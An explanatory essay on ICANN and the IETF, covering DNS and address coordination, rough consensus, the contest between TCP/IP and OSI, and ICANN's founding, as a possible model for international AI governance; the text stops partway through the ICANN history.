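# Internet governance through ICANN and the IETF as a precedent for governing AI

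## What the internet's coordinating bodies do, and why AI is compared with them

Internet governance is how governments, companies, engineers and civil-society groups make shared rules for the internet. The internet is a collection of separately owned networks that exchange traffic voluntarily, and no organisation runs all of it. The networks still need some common rules and identifiers so that messages from one network can be interpreted in another. Two non-state bodies manage most of these. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which began in 1986, writes most of the protocols, the technical rules by which computers exchange data. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California non-profit founded in 1998, coordinates domain names and other identifiers that must be unique worldwide.

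Neither ICANN nor the IETF was created by a treaty or is part of a government. Yet their work has held together a network that crosses almost every border, which is why people who want international rules for AI study them. Some hope to use the same approach to govern frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the most capable level yet built. Others have narrower uses in mind, such as setting the formats in which AI programs exchange data. Whether the approach fits AI depends on what the two bodies do, and a single visit to a website illustrates most of it.

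### One web request

ICANN explains in an introductory guide that when a person types www.example.org into a browser, the request depends on two unique identifiers, the domain name and the Internet Protocol (IP) address. It also depends on a standard set of protocol parameters that the computers at both ends share.

Networks deliver data to numeric addresses, so the browser needs the IP address for the name. It sends the name to a resolver, a lookup server that the person's internet provider usually operates. The resolver works through the name from right to left. It first queries one of the internet's root servers, which hold copies of the root zone, the single file that lists every top-level domain (.org, .com, .ke and so on) and where to find its servers. The reply gives the location of the .org servers. The .org servers return the location of the servers for example.org, which return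 its IP address, such as 192.0.2.10. Resolvers store answers for a while, so most requests skip some steps, but every stored answer originally depended on information from the root. This lookup system is called the Domain Name System (DNS).

The domain name system (DNS) works only if there is one root. Suppose two organisations each published a root zone, and the two files disagreed about .org. The *IAB Technical Comment on the Unique DNS Root* (2000) explains that people with different internet providers could then click on the same link and arrive at different sites. Their software would not warn them, because the DNS cannot detect conflicting definitions of a name and choose between them. Rival authorities could divide the names between them only if they agreed on how to do it. The Internet Architecture Board (IAB), a committee of senior engineers who work alongside the IETF, imagined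 a rule that gives one authority every name with an odd number of characters and another every name with an even number. That would prevent clashes, but only because both authorities had accepted a single set of rules, which amounts to a single name space.

The argument establishes that the public internet needs one list of top-level domains, but not who should keep the list or which names belong on it. Governments and companies have fought over those two questions. ICANN currently coordinates what goes into the root zone, as well as policy for names registered directly under generic domains such as .org and .com. The operator of each top-level domain keeps the list of names beneath it.

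Once the browser has an address, it can send its request. Each network on the route reads the destination number and passes the data along, which fails if two parties hold the same number. The supply of addresses is also limited. The older and still common version of the Internet Protocol uses addresses of 32 binary digits, which allows about 4.3 billion of them. *The Internet Numbers Registry System* (Housley, Curran and colleagues, 2013) describes the hierarchy that distributes them. ICANN, at the top, allocates large blocks to five regional registries: AfriNIC for Africa, APNIC for parts of Asia and the Pacific, ARIN for North America, LACNIC for Latin America, and RIPE NCC for Europe, the Middle East and parts of Asia. The regional registries pass smaller blocks to local ones, often internet providers, which supply their customers. To take RIPE NCC's own example, the global list shows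 that it is responsible for the roughly 16.8 million addresses that begin with 185.

This hierarchy keeps the numbers unique and lets routers treat a whole block as one destination, without which the routing system would struggle to grow. Housley and colleagues acknowledge that the system's goals can conflict with each other and with the interests of particular users, and they look to policies that the internet community develops for the compromises. So even here, where uniqueness may be a technical need, how much of a limited pool each party gets is a political matter.

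Finally, the browser and the web server have to exchange messages in a form both can process. The IETF publishes the specifications for this, including HTTP, the protocol for requesting and sending web pages. Specifications often leave some values unspecified, and everyone must use the same ones. For instance, secure web traffic goes by convention to port 443 on the receiving machine, which works because software makers take the number from the same public list. The IETF decides which lists its protocols need, and ICANN maintains them.

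The work of keeping these master lists of top-level domains, address blocks and protocol parameters is called the IANA functions, after the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority. The Authority is a role filled by ICANN rather than an organisation. According to the IETF, the role exists because a few key parts of the internet have a technical need for central coordination, even though the internet is famous for lacking it.

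### What the bodies leave to others

Suppose the site at www.example.org sells counterfeit medicine. The name, address and protocol all work as they should, and none of the bodies that look after them is responsible for judging the page. Under *Mission, Commitments and Core Values*, the opening article of its bylaws, ICANN may not, outside its narrow mission, impose rules on services that use the internet's identifiers or on the content of those services. In the same article, ICANN disclaims any regulatory authority from a government. In its training slides, it assigns control of content to content providers, regulators and national law enforcement.

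According to ICANN's *Spam, Phishing, and Website Content* (2017), ICANN cannot stop spam, but its agreements with the companies that run and sell domain names require them to investigate and report abuse. Its bylaws allow it to enforce such agreements. These contracts give ICANN some power over the businesses that depend on its lists, but it has almost none over anyone else.

The IETF has even less authority. *IETF Mission Statement* (Alvestrand, 2004) defines a standard as a description of how to do a thing for those who say they are doing it that way. The IETF doesn't try to require or police its use. A company that ignores a standard breaks no rule, but its product may not work with other people's products. The regional registries record who holds a block of addresses, but the registry system doesn't govern whether or how the holder announces those addresses to other networks. Network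 owners decide what cables to lay and with whom to connect. Most of the conduct that worries people online, such as fraud, harassment and surveillance, is outside these bodies' responsibilities.

### Who makes the rules

These bodies also differ from ordinary regulators in who takes part. Their model is multistakeholder governance, in which companies, engineers, civil society and governments all help make the rules, and governments have no exclusive right to decide. Multilateral governance is rule-making by states, usually through a treaty or a UN body. The standard example in this field is the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. Companies can join much of the ITU's technical work, but its treaties are agreements among its member states.

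ICANN gives governments a subordinate role. According to the London think tank Chatham House, "supporting organisations" develop policy on names and addresses, while governments sit on one of several committees that advise the board. The board may reject the governments' advice, although successive changes to the bylaws have strengthened its duty to explain why. The US government intended this from the start, and in 1998 it wanted the private sector to lead the management of domain names. The language of "private-sector led" gave way to that of a bottom-up, multistakeholder process only after the UN's World Summit on the Information Society.

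Governments have long disagreed about which of the two models to use. Russia, China and Iran favour the multilateral model, while the United States and the European Union support the multistakeholder one. European officials have still had doubts, because it is odd for sovereign states to rank below the directors of a private corporation. Chatham House, which wrote for an EU audience and is broadly sympathetic to the multistakeholder model, criticises ICANN's process for giving every participant equal standing, however self-interested, and for having weak means of breaking a deadlock or asserting the public interest. That criticism matters for AI, where a few companies have a great deal of money at stake.

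Still, the two terms describe who writes a rule, and you can't tell much from them about whether anyone will follow it. Countries can quietly ignore a treaty they have signed, while a rule written by a committee of engineers can be followed worldwide for decades. Compliance depends at least as much on what the parties could gain by breaking the rule, and those gains may be very different for some of AI's tasks than for the internet's.

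### When an agreed rule holds and when it breaks

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show the difference simply. Suppose two firms make products that must exchange data, and each firm picks format X or format Y. If they pick the same format, the products work together and each firm earns 3. Otherwise, each earns 0. In each cell of the table, Firm A's payoff is on the left and Firm B's is on the right.

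| | Firm B uses X | Firm B uses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A uses X** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Firm A uses Y** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

If each firm chooses by coin toss, they match half the time and each earns 1.5 on average. If they agree on X, Firm A expects B to use X, so A earns 3 by keeping the agreement and 0 by breaking it. The same is true for B. Neither firm needs to be monitored or threatened, because breaking the agreement automatically leaves it worse off. This is a coordination problem, in which everyone gains by making the same choice, so an agreed rule largely enforces itself.

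The agreement may still be hard to reach. Suppose A invented format X, B invented format Y, and a match on either format is worth 4 to its inventor and 2 to the other firm. They could argue for years about which to adopt. But once they settle on X, B gets 2 by staying and 0 by leaving, so it stays. So quarrels over a standard do not by themselves show that the standard will fail.

The DNS root works in much the same way. Every resolver keeps its own list of root server addresses, so, as the Internet Architecture Board observed, each resolver in effect relies on the root its operator chooses. An operator could switch to a rival root at any time, but some names would then stop working or lead somewhere different from where they lead for everyone else, which is enough to deter most operators.

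The same two firms now face a different decision. Each has developed a profitable but risky product and must decide whether to hold it back. If both hold back, they earn 3 each. If neither does, the damage leaves them with 1 each. If only one does, it earns 0, and its rival takes the market and earns 4.

| | Firm B holds back | Firm B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
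| **Firm A releases** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the firms promise each other to hold back. If A expects B to hold back, A earns 3 by holding back too and 4 by releasing. If A expects B to release, A earns 0 by holding back and 1 by releasing. A earns more by releasing in either case, and the same is true for B, so both release and earn 1 each when they could have earned 3. This is a collective-action problem, in which all gain if all comply but each gains more by not complying. Game theorists call the two-player form the prisoner's dilemma. Promising to hold back doesn't solve the problem because it doesn't change the payoffs.

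In this example, if releasing always brings a penalty greater than 1, holding back is the better choice whatever the rival does. If firms that break the rule are only sometimes caught, the penalty must be larger. A firm that loses 4 when caught, for instance, must face a more than one in four chance of being caught. An agreement of this sort therefore needs someone who can find out what the firms are doing and someone who can penalize those that break it. The IETF does neither, and ICANN does both only for the companies under contract to it.

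The contrast is less sharp when firms face the same choice repeatedly, because they may then restrain each other without an outside authority by threatening to end all future cooperation after one breach. With these payoffs, the threat is sufficient if each firm values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. But it works only if the firms can see each other's breaches and no single breach decides the contest permanently.

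The other qualification concerns the 4 that a firm gets by releasing the product alone. If the product were so dangerous that releasing it alone brought only 2, a firm that trusted its rival to hold back would do better to hold back too. The task would again be a coordination problem, though a fragile one, because a firm that expected its rival to release would release as well. People who disagree about AI governance often disagree, in effect, about how much a company would gain by releasing a dangerous model alone.

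A shared format for connecting AI systems to outside tools looks much like the data-format table, while an agreement to delay a powerful and lucrative model looks more like the table about the risky product. Proposals for "AI governance" often include both kinds of task, so it is easy to treat the internet's success at one as evidence about the other.

The comparison became a subject of dispute in autumn 2026. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), led jointly by Finland and Norway and published by the President of the Republic of Finland, proposed that UN member states explore a new international institution for frontier AI. More than 30 countries signed it, according to Komaitis (2026). In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, Komaitis responded with the example of the internet, where many bodies each have a limited job and there is no single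 centre of authority.

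## How the IETF came to decide by rough consensus

The decentralised arrangement that Komaitis recommends to governments began inside a US military research project. In the late 1960s the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the US Department of Defense, paid for the ARPANET, a network that joined computers at universities and laboratories. A contractor built the switches that carried the data, but nobody had decided how the computers themselves should communicate. That job fell to a loose group of graduate students and young researchers at the first sites, who called themselves the Network Working Group. They had no formal authority and half expected someone more senior to take over.

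In April 1969 Steve Crocker, a student at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote the group's first memo and called it a Request for Comments (RFC), partly to avoid sounding presumptuous. Anyone at a participating site could write later memos, which could contain unfinished ideas and be as short as one sentence. The IETF still publishes its standards in the same series, under rules that *The Internet Standards Process* (Bradner, 1996) set out, but the period for comments is now over by the time a standard becomes an RFC. Many other RFCs are only experiments, reports or advice.

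During the 1970s Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn designed the core of what became TCP/IP, also with ARPA's money. The Internet Protocol (IP) carries packets of data across separate networks, and the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) puts the packets back in order and has lost ones resent. The Defense Department made the ARPANET's computers switch to TCP/IP on 1 January 1983, so the internet's most important standard first spread by order of the organisation paying for the network.

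The IETF held its first meeting in January 1986, with 21 people, all funded by the US government. It admitted equipment makers later that year and eventually anyone who wanted to come, but it has never had members. Bradner's *IETF Working Group Guidelines and Procedures* (1998) describes participants as individual technical contributors who do not formally represent organisations, although their employers often pay for their time.

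### Why TCP/IP beat OSI

TCP/IP had a rival with much better official credentials, a full set of network standards called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). Two international bodies negotiated OSI from the late 1970s: the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, and the CCITT, the ITU's committee for telephone and telegraph standards, where state telephone monopolies had great influence. The historian Andrew Russell remarks in *The Internet That Wasn't* (2013) that if OSI had succeeded, the internet as we know it would never have appeared.

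OSI had a counterpart for almost everything the internet's engineers were building. CircleID's *How the Clinton Village Transformed Internet Paradigms* (2016), an opinion piece, lists CLNP as the counterpart to IP, X.500 to the domain name system, and X.400 to internet email. For much of the 1980s OSI looked like the safe choice. European governments backed it, and the US government told its agencies to buy OSI products from 1990. The computer maker DEC began moving its proprietary network system to OSI in 1987, according to the Computer History Museum.

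OSI's problems came partly from its procedure. Its committees wrote specifications before implementing them, so engineers discovered problems late. The delegations also wanted different things, and a committee could satisfy them all by including every preference in the standard. OSI's counterpart to TCP, for example, came in five versions. As a result, two products could both follow OSI and still be unable to exchange data.

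Noel Chiappa, an internet engineer of the period, thought Russell's history accurate but too concerned with the standards process. In *OSI*, a message to a mailing list on internet history, Chiappa (2013) put more weight on TCP/IP's head start, because a network is worth more to a new user when more people are already on it. Later in the message, which Fidelman (2013) quotes in *OSI*, Chiappa added that the average user did not care whether the IETF's process was more effective than ISO's. The head start is another case of the coordination problem, except that one format already had most of the users when the other firms chose.

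TCP/IP was also free. The University of California at Berkeley included it in its version of the Unix operating system, which many universities and laboratories used. By the end of the 1980s, a computer science department could join the internet without buying any network software.

According to Andrew Sullivan, a former head of the Internet Society, Russell's later book argues that OSI's old-fashioned governance was in an important sense more open than the work that produced TCP/IP, whose designers had to satisfy only one customer, the US Defense Department. Dave Crocker (2026) quotes Sullivan's message in *A revolution in Internet point-of-view*.

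By that argument, TCP/IP's victory over OSI is weak evidence for rough consensus. A small group with a single funder designed TCP/IP before the IETF existed, and the IETF wrote down most of its present procedure after the contest was largely over. OSI's committees had a harder job, since they included companies and governments with opposed interests from the start. Some of their work is still in use, including X.509, the format of the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity.

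### The revolt of 1992

By the early 1990s the internet was growing so fast that engineers worried it would run out of addresses and that routing tables would grow too large. IP needed a successor, and in June 1992 the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), meeting in Kobe, Japan, decided to base it on CLNP, a protocol that had longer addresses and was already in some products.

The IAB then had the final say over internet standards. Its members were mostly respected figures from the ARPA years, and the IETF's participants had no part in choosing them. IETF groups were still comparing several candidates when they learned of the IAB's decision. It looked to many of them as if a small committee had overruled the people doing the work, in favour of OSI.

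People who were there disagree about which of the two mattered more. Dave Crocker, Steve Crocker's brother, sat on the IETF's steering group at the time. Crocker (2013), in *OSI*, recalls that CLNP had a reasonable chance of winning on its merits until the IAB cut the evaluation short, and that the revolt was about how the IAB used its authority. John Day, who had worked on OSI, replied that the ground rules had made the answer "anything but CLNP". Crocker insisted that this was untrue before Kobe and left open whether it became true afterwards. Another participant thought the IAB had made a mistake but the community had overreacted. These recollections from two decades later don't settle the matter, but they agree that the IAB had misjudged how much the participants would accept from it.

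The IETF met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the following month. David Clark, an MIT computer scientist who had earlier chaired the IAB, gave a talk there that supplied the IETF's motto: "We reject: kings, presidents and voting. We believe in: rough consensus and running code." *'Rough consensus and running code' and the Internet-OSI standards war* (Russell, 2006) treats the phrase as a statement of the engineers' political values as well as their technical ones.

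The rest of the talk was less triumphant. In slide text reproduced in BMann Consulting's *Rough Consensus And Running Code*, Clark called OSI the standards elephant of yesterday and added that the elephant of today was "right here". Clark also listed four things the IETF wanted from its process, which no procedure can fully provide together: openness so that all voices could be heard, closure so that work could progress, speed to keep up with reality, and slowness to leave time to think.

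The IAB withdrew its plan, and in 1994 the IETF chose a different successor, IPv6. The larger change was that the IAB gave the power to approve standards to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), the IETF's own management committee, and that participants gained a way to choose the members of both bodies. Crocker thought that only personal respect for its members saved the IAB from abolition.

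### From draft to RFC

Bradner's two rulebooks, from 1996 and 1998, still supply most of the procedure. *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), a new edition of the first, incorporates three decades of amendments. It was in its working group's last call in July 2026, according to the IETF's *Process Document Consolidation (procon)* page. The route to a standard is much the same in both editions.

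An engineer who has designed a protocol for copying large files between data centres can write it up as an Internet-Draft and post it in the IETF's public collection. Anyone may do this, so a draft has no formal status. It expires after six months unless someone revises it, and under Bradner's 1996 rules, vendors should not claim compliance with it.

The draft then needs a working group, which is open to anyone and drafts a standard on one subject. If no group covers the subject, supporters can ask for up to two exploratory sessions at IETF meetings. The steering group decides whether to create a new working group and approves its charter, which lists its tasks and deadlines. Under Bradner's 1998 guidelines, the work usually needs four or five people in management roles, at least one or two dozen others, and interest from more than one vendor. The IETF should also be able to influence the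 technology, which may not be possible if an industry consortium already controls the design. This problem has come up again with protocols for AI agents.

Next, the group's chair decides whether to adopt the draft as a starting point. *Making Decisions in IETF Working Groups* (Nottingham and Resnick, 2026), a proposed update to the 1998 guidelines, explains that adoption requires consultation but not consensus, because a group that already agreed on the content would be nearly ready to publish it. From then on the group controls the text. The engineer may stay on as editor but must write down what the group decides. Most of the argument takes place on a public mailing list, and participants must bring any new decision from a meeting back to the list so that people who couldn't travel can object.

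When the text seems finished, the working group's chair issues a last call, the final request for objections before a draft moves forward. It normally lasts two weeks. If the chair finds rough consensus, the draft goes to an area director, who oversees the working groups in a field such as security. The area directors and the IETF's chair form the steering group, which announces a second last call to the whole IETF. This one must last at least two weeks, or four if the draft did not come from a working group, and anyone may comment.

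The steering group then approves the draft or returns it. It judges technical quality as well as procedure, since a working group can reach what Bradner's 1998 guidelines call "good working group consensus about a bad design". The guidelines warn that this may happen when newcomers don't know the internet's architecture. An approved draft becomes an RFC with a permanent number, and a later revision gets a new one.

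Anyone who thinks a working group ignored their views or made a serious technical mistake can appeal, even if they took no part in the group. The complaint goes first to the chair, then to the area director, the steering group and the IAB, whose decision on technical merit is final. The IAB can annul a steering group decision but can't replace it with its own, so it could not repeat what it did at Kobe. Only a complaint that the rules themselves are unfair can go further, to the trustees of the Internet Society, the IETF's parent organisation. Appellants must start within two months. The bodies that hear appeals have no fixed deadline, which Salz and Bradner deliberately left unchanged because they value real agreement above speed.

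### Weighing objections instead of counting people

At several of these steps, a chair has to decide whether the group has reached rough consensus. Bradner's 1998 text is vague about what that means. The group's "dominant view" should prevail, though not through volume or persistence. Agreement by 51% of the group is too little, and 99% is more than enough. A reader could easily conclude that rough consensus is a vote with a high but unspecified threshold.

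Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, rejects that reading. For Resnick, a group has rough consensus when it has considered and answered every objection, even if some participants still disagree. The group must address each objection but need not accommodate it. In one of Resnick's examples, a participant complains that protocol X is a hack and that protocol Y is more elegant and easier to program. The others agree that Y is more elegant, but they keep X because they already have a lot of code that resembles it and think an untested design is more likely to leave products unable to work together. They have addressed the objection by understanding it and explaining what outweighs it, without accommodating it by changing the design. The chair can declare rough consensus even though the objector is still unhappy.

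Resnick would therefore have chairs ask whether anyone can't live with a proposal, and why, instead of asking whether everyone likes it. Apparent agreement doesn't count if a minority gave up from exhaustion while its technical point remained unanswered. Nor does it count if two factions each dropped their objections to the other's proposal and included both, which leaves the standard with two unexamined faults. OSI's five versions of one protocol look a lot like the product of such a bargain.

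The IETF's custom of humming is meant to discourage vote-counting. At a meeting, the chair may ask those in favour of an option to hum, and then those against. This shows the chair roughly where support lies without producing a count. If option A gets a much louder hum than option B, the chair might first ask A's opponents what is wrong with it. If one of them points out a fatal flaw, the group turns to B. The hum is meant to start a discussion, but Resnick complains that chairs increasingly use it to end one. Hums are also easy to manipulate, since some people hum louder than others and the order of the questions can change the result.

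Two examples show how far this is from voting. In the first, over 100 people are active in a working group, and nearly all want to go ahead with a protocol. A few object that it will congest the network and has no mechanism for slowing down when that happens, a fault the file-copying protocol could easily have. At last call, 100 people write that the document is ready. There is still not even rough consensus, because no one has answered the objection.

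Resnick's second example is harder to accept. Half a dozen experts are designing a protocol, and one of them wants to use a new algorithm that runs especially well on certain hardware. The others answer that the existing algorithm is well understood, widely used and adequate on the same hardware. That expert then recruits 100 people, mostly colleagues who have never taken part before, to send messages in favour of the new algorithm. The chair asks each recruit for new information, and none replies. Resnick would allow the chair to find rough consensus for the existing algorithm, even though about five people support it and 100 oppose it.

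The IETF has such a strange rule because it has no membership list. If it decided by counting people, a large company could win by telling its staff to send emails. The rule removes that advantage, but it gives a lot of power to the chair, who has to judge which objections are sound and which replies are adequate. Resnick admits that the second case would be a chair's hardest call and extremely difficult for an appeals body to review. As safeguards, Nottingham and Resnick propose that chairs should not judge consensus on their own documents and must publish their reasons when they override an objection after full discussion.

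*Review of: draft-resnick-on-consensus-05* (2013) objected that Resnick's draft changed the IETF's existing practice while claiming to clarify it, and pointed to the older text about the dominant view. The objection has some merit, because Resnick's document is informational and not binding, while Bradner's 1998 text remains in the rules. Nottingham and Resnick now want to delete the references to the dominant view and percentages, which they call misleading and inconsistent with what groups do. As of August 2026, their proposal was an individual draft with no official standing.

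ISO's current definition of consensus requires the absence of sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. The IETF's test for rough consensus would usually give the same answer. The two differ when an objection is well founded, the objector won't withdraw it, and the group thinks every alternative is worse. An ISO committee would then have no consensus, but an IETF chair could still declare one. That makes it harder for one powerful interest to block a standard, and also easier for the IETF to proceed over an opponent who is partly right.

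Some groups still can't reach consensus. *Alternative Decision Making Processes for Consensus-Blocked Decisions in the IETF* (Hardie, 2004) proposes experimental methods for groups that agree a decision is needed but can't agree on what it should be. These methods include outside reviewers and, for some choices, a random draw.

### When the code has to run

The other half of Clark's motto, "running code", is a looser requirement than it sounds. A specification enters the standards track as a Proposed Standard, which usually requires no implementation. The steering group may require one if the protocol affects the core of the internet or could disrupt its operation.

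Bradner's 1996 rules placed two levels above Proposed Standard. To become a Draft Standard, a specification needed at least two independent implementations, built from different code, that worked together. The requirement covered every option and feature, and any that two implementations had not demonstrated had to be removed. This tested the document as well as the design, because if two teams work from the same text and their products can't communicate, the text is probably unclear or incomplete. The highest level, Internet Standard, also required substantial use.

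The IETF merged the upper two levels in 2011. According to Salz and Bradner, an Internet Standard now needs two independent, interoperating implementations that are widely deployed and have worked well in practice. It must have no known errors that would stop a new product from working with existing ones, and no unused features that greatly increase its complexity. If the technology requires a patent licence, at least two parties must have obtained one separately.

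The lowest level, Proposed Standard, has gained status. The 1996 rules described Proposed Standards as immature and advised against using them where disruption would matter. The 2026 edition describes them as good enough to deploy on the internet. Many widely used protocols never advance beyond this level, so they never undergo the formal test of running code.

The IETF only occasionally requires running code before it approves a standard, but engineers usually write code early because it helps them win arguments. Nottingham and Resnick allow chairs to consider implementers' interest when assessing support for a design, and they treat a working implementation as stronger evidence than a promise to build one.

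### How participants choose and remove leaders

Much is left to the judgement of chairs and area directors, so it matters who appoints them. Area directors choose the working group chairs and can replace them. A nominating committee selects the area directors, the IETF's chair and most of the IAB.

The IETF has no electorate, so the committee chooses its leaders. Each year, a random draw picks the committee's ten voting members from volunteers who have recently taken part in the IETF's work, for instance by attending three of its last five meetings. The organisers use a published formula and unpredictable public numbers, such as lottery results, so that anyone can check the draw. No more than two of the ten may have the same main employer, so a company whose staff made up 40% of the volunteers would get at most two seats, rather than the four it could expect from an unrestricted draw.

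The ten members confidentially collect comments on the candidates and nominate one person for each post. The IAB must confirm the nominees for the steering group, and the Internet Society's trustees must confirm those for the IAB. Terms last two years, and about half end each year, so a single committee can't replace everyone at once.

Participants can also try to remove a leader before the term ends. Twenty people eligible for the nominating committee can petition for a recall. Another committee, again of ten people chosen by lot, then investigates, and removal takes three-quarters of the votes cast. Removal is difficult, but in 1992 IETF participants had no such procedure to use against the IAB.

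Choosing the committee at random from volunteers protects it from capture by any one company, but doesn't make it representative of people who never volunteer. Attending IETF meetings takes time and often money, so most volunteers are people whose employers consider the work worthwhile.

### What the procedure takes for granted

The IETF's procedure works best when participants want roughly the same thing. The engineers who argued over protocols X and Y both wanted products to work together, so each could in principle persuade the other with a fact about code or risk. If one side wants a standard to restrict what the other sells, there may be no such fact. The IETF's group on AI training preferences has had this difficulty because publishers and AI developers have conflicting interests. Nottingham and Resnick state that the process assumes good faith, and that a participant who objects only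 to cause delay can stall a group indefinitely. A chair can set aside an objection that the objector can't explain, but a well-funded company can usually raise an objection that takes months to answer, and it has a reason to do so if it profits while there is no rule.

The IETF also assumes that it can correct mistakes. It publishes a Proposed Standard expecting that use will expose its faults, then revises the document or reclassifies it as "Historic". Replacing a protocol that everyone uses can be slow and expensive, as the search for IP's successor had already begun to show in 1992, but the old version usually keeps working in the meantime. Learning from deployment is much less attractive when the first serious failure could cause harm that no later version can repair.

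The third assumption is that people who lose an argument can walk away. Bradner describes the internet as resting on "voluntary adherence" to open protocols, and the expert with the elegant algorithm is still free to sell it. This freedom is much of why it is tolerable for a chair to overrule a sound objection on behalf of people who never voted. But it belongs mainly to those who build and run networks. Nottingham and Resnick acknowledge that the IETF's decisions increasingly affect people who take no part in them, and someone who buys a phone has no practical way to refuse the protocols its maker built in.

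## How ICANN was created and how its rules bind, 1994 to 2005

The contract for a .com name binds the registrant to rules that ICANN wrote, whereas engineers have no contractual duty to follow IETF standards. ICANN acquired the power to set these rules between its founding in autumn 1998 and the end of 1999, mostly from the US government, which had gained control of the root zone more or less by accident.

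### Jon Postel's lists

Jon Postel, one of the students who worked on the ARPANET at the University of California, Los Angeles, took on the job of recording which names and numbers were in use. *Wrong Turn in Cyberspace* (Froomkin, 2000), a law professor's history and critique of ICANN, quotes the 1972 memo in which Postel suggested the role: "I propose that there be a czar (me?)". He did the work until his death in 1998, mostly from the University of Southern California, where his small operation became known as IANA. According to *Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (NTIA, 1998), a US Department of Commerce policy statement, he kept the lists under contracts with the military research agency that had paid for the ARPANET.

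In a memo of March 1994, Postel set out short rules for assigning domain names. A country's top-level domain went to the first applicant who had a decent internet connection, acted fairly and was acceptable to local users. To avoid deciding what counted as a country, Postel relied on ISO's published list of two-letter codes. ICANN used the same method in 2000, when it created .ps for the Palestinian territories after ISO had added the code. Under Postel's rules, if two people wanted the same name, the registration office only had to give each the other's contact details. Applicants were responsible for complying with trademark law.

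The early system for managing domain names worked while names were worth little. From 1993 the National Science Foundation, a US agency that funds research, paid the company Network Solutions to register names in .com, .org and .net. In 1995 it let the company charge users $50 a year for each name, which made a monopoly on clerical work lucrative. In February 1996 the company had registered fewer than 300,000 names. By May 2000 the domains it managed held more than 14 million, according to ITU's *Management of Internet Domain Names and Addresses* (2000).

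Network Solutions waited 30 days before it sent a bill, so speculators could register names without paying and look for buyers. Some, known as cybersquatters, took names that matched companies' trademarks. One asked the camera company Panavision for $13,000 for panavision.com. American courts ruled against him in 1996 and 1998, but a lawsuit would have cost most companies more than buying the name. Network Solutions feared that trademark owners would sue it too, so it began to freeze a name whenever someone produced an earlier trademark on the identical word, unless the name's holder also had a trademark.

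In 1996 Postel proposed to ease the shortage and create some competition by adding up to 150 top-level domains, run by up to 50 new companies. This was technically easy, but many trademark owners opposed any new domains until there was a way to protect their brands in them. It was also unclear who had the right to decide. In March 1997 a firm called PGP Media asked Network Solutions to add some 530 top-level domains to the root zone. Network Solutions answered that only IANA could authorise them. IANA replied that it had no authority over Network Solutions and could not create domains without a consensus of the internet community. Network Solutions then asked the National Science Foundation, which told it not to add any. PGP Media sued and lost, but the dispute had made it clear that the National Science Foundation, through its contract with Network Solutions, had the final say over new domains.

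### The Geneva plan and the redirected servers

Postel and the Internet Society had meanwhile tried to settle the matter without the US government. In September 1996 they set up a committee that included the ITU, the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO, the UN agency for patents and trademarks) and a trademark owners' association. The committee produced the Generic Top-Level Domain Memorandum of Understanding (gTLD-MoU), under which competing companies around the world would sell names in seven new domains while a neutral operator kept the database. Mediators and arbitrators would handle trademark disputes through WIPO, and a council with seats for different interest groups would oversee policy.

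About 80 organisations signed the memorandum in Geneva on 1 May 1997, according to Crocker's *a view of Geneva meeting* (1997). The ITU held the signed text, and its secretary-general, Tarjanne, subtitled his speech at the meeting, *Internet Governance* (1997), "towards voluntary multilateralism". Critics complained that engineers had dominated the committee and that business had too little say. Network Solutions called shared domains unworkable. The memorandum also depended on access to a root zone that its signatories didn't control. In July 1997 President Clinton told the Commerce Department to privatise the domain name system on American terms.

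Network Solutions ran the "A" root server, which held the master copy of the root zone, and the other 12 root servers copied from it every day. On 28 January 1998, when Ira Magaziner, a White House adviser, was about to publish the government's plan, Postel emailed the operators of the servers that neither Network Solutions nor the government controlled and asked them to copy from his own machine instead. Most did. His file was identical, so users noticed nothing, but if the operators had kept copying from his machine, Postel could later have added a top-level domain on his own.

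Magaziner told Postel to reverse the change, and Postel complied and called the episode a test. Magaziner was later quoted as having warned him of criminal charges, although Froomkin doubts that any statute applied. Because the operators trusted Postel, he had been able to move much of the root system in a day, but he could not keep it there once the government that funded his work objected.

### The White Paper and a new corporation

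Two days later the Commerce Department published its plan, known as the Green Paper, as a proposed regulation. Under it, the government itself would have added up to five new top-level domains. The department received more than 650 comments. *Testimony of J. Beckwith Burr*, a Commerce official's account to Congress, reported nearly unanimous support for handing the system to a private non-profit corporation. There was much less agreement on the details, and the objectors included trademark owners and foreign registration companies.

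The US Department of Commerce gave up on issuing a regulation and in June 1998 published the White Paper, a statement of policy without the force of law. In it, the government invited the private sector to form a corporation, which it would recognise and to which it would transfer its role by 30 September 2000. The corporation had to have its headquarters in the United States and directors from around the world, and government officials could not sit on its board.

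Postel and his lawyer, Joe Sims, incorporated ICANN that autumn. They chose its first directors in private, looking for respected people who had taken no part in the fights over domain names and therefore knew little about them. Postel was to supply the expertise as chief technical officer, but he died on 16 October, before the government had approved the plan. His reputation was supposed to make up for ICANN's lack of any other mandate.

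In November the Commerce Department signed an agreement with ICANN to study how to privatise the system. ICANN would conduct the study by running the system as if it were already private, and the department could end the agreement with 120 days' notice. ICANN still had almost no income. Its plan to charge $1 for every domain name failed after complaints in Congress, and ICANN survived on donations and about $1 million in loans, mostly from technology companies. Network Solutions, the one business that could have funded ICANN adequately, refused to recognise its authority.

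### How a private rule becomes binding

In November 1999, the Commerce Department pressed Network Solutions into a set of agreements with ICANN. Network Solutions kept the .com database for at least four more years. In return, it accepted ICANN's policies, promised not to set up a rival root, and agreed to take registrations only from sellers that ICANN had accredited. That last promise allowed ICANN to apply its rules to every customer in .com, .org and .net through a chain of contracts.

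| Who signs | What they get | What they accept |
|---|---|---|
| Registry, which keeps the list of names in a top-level domain | A place in the root zone | ICANN's policies, and registrations only through accredited registrars |
| Registrar, which sells names to the public | Access to the registry's list | A duty to put ICANN's required terms in every customer's contract |
| Registrant, who uses the name | A name that works worldwide | Those terms, including the procedure for trademark disputes |

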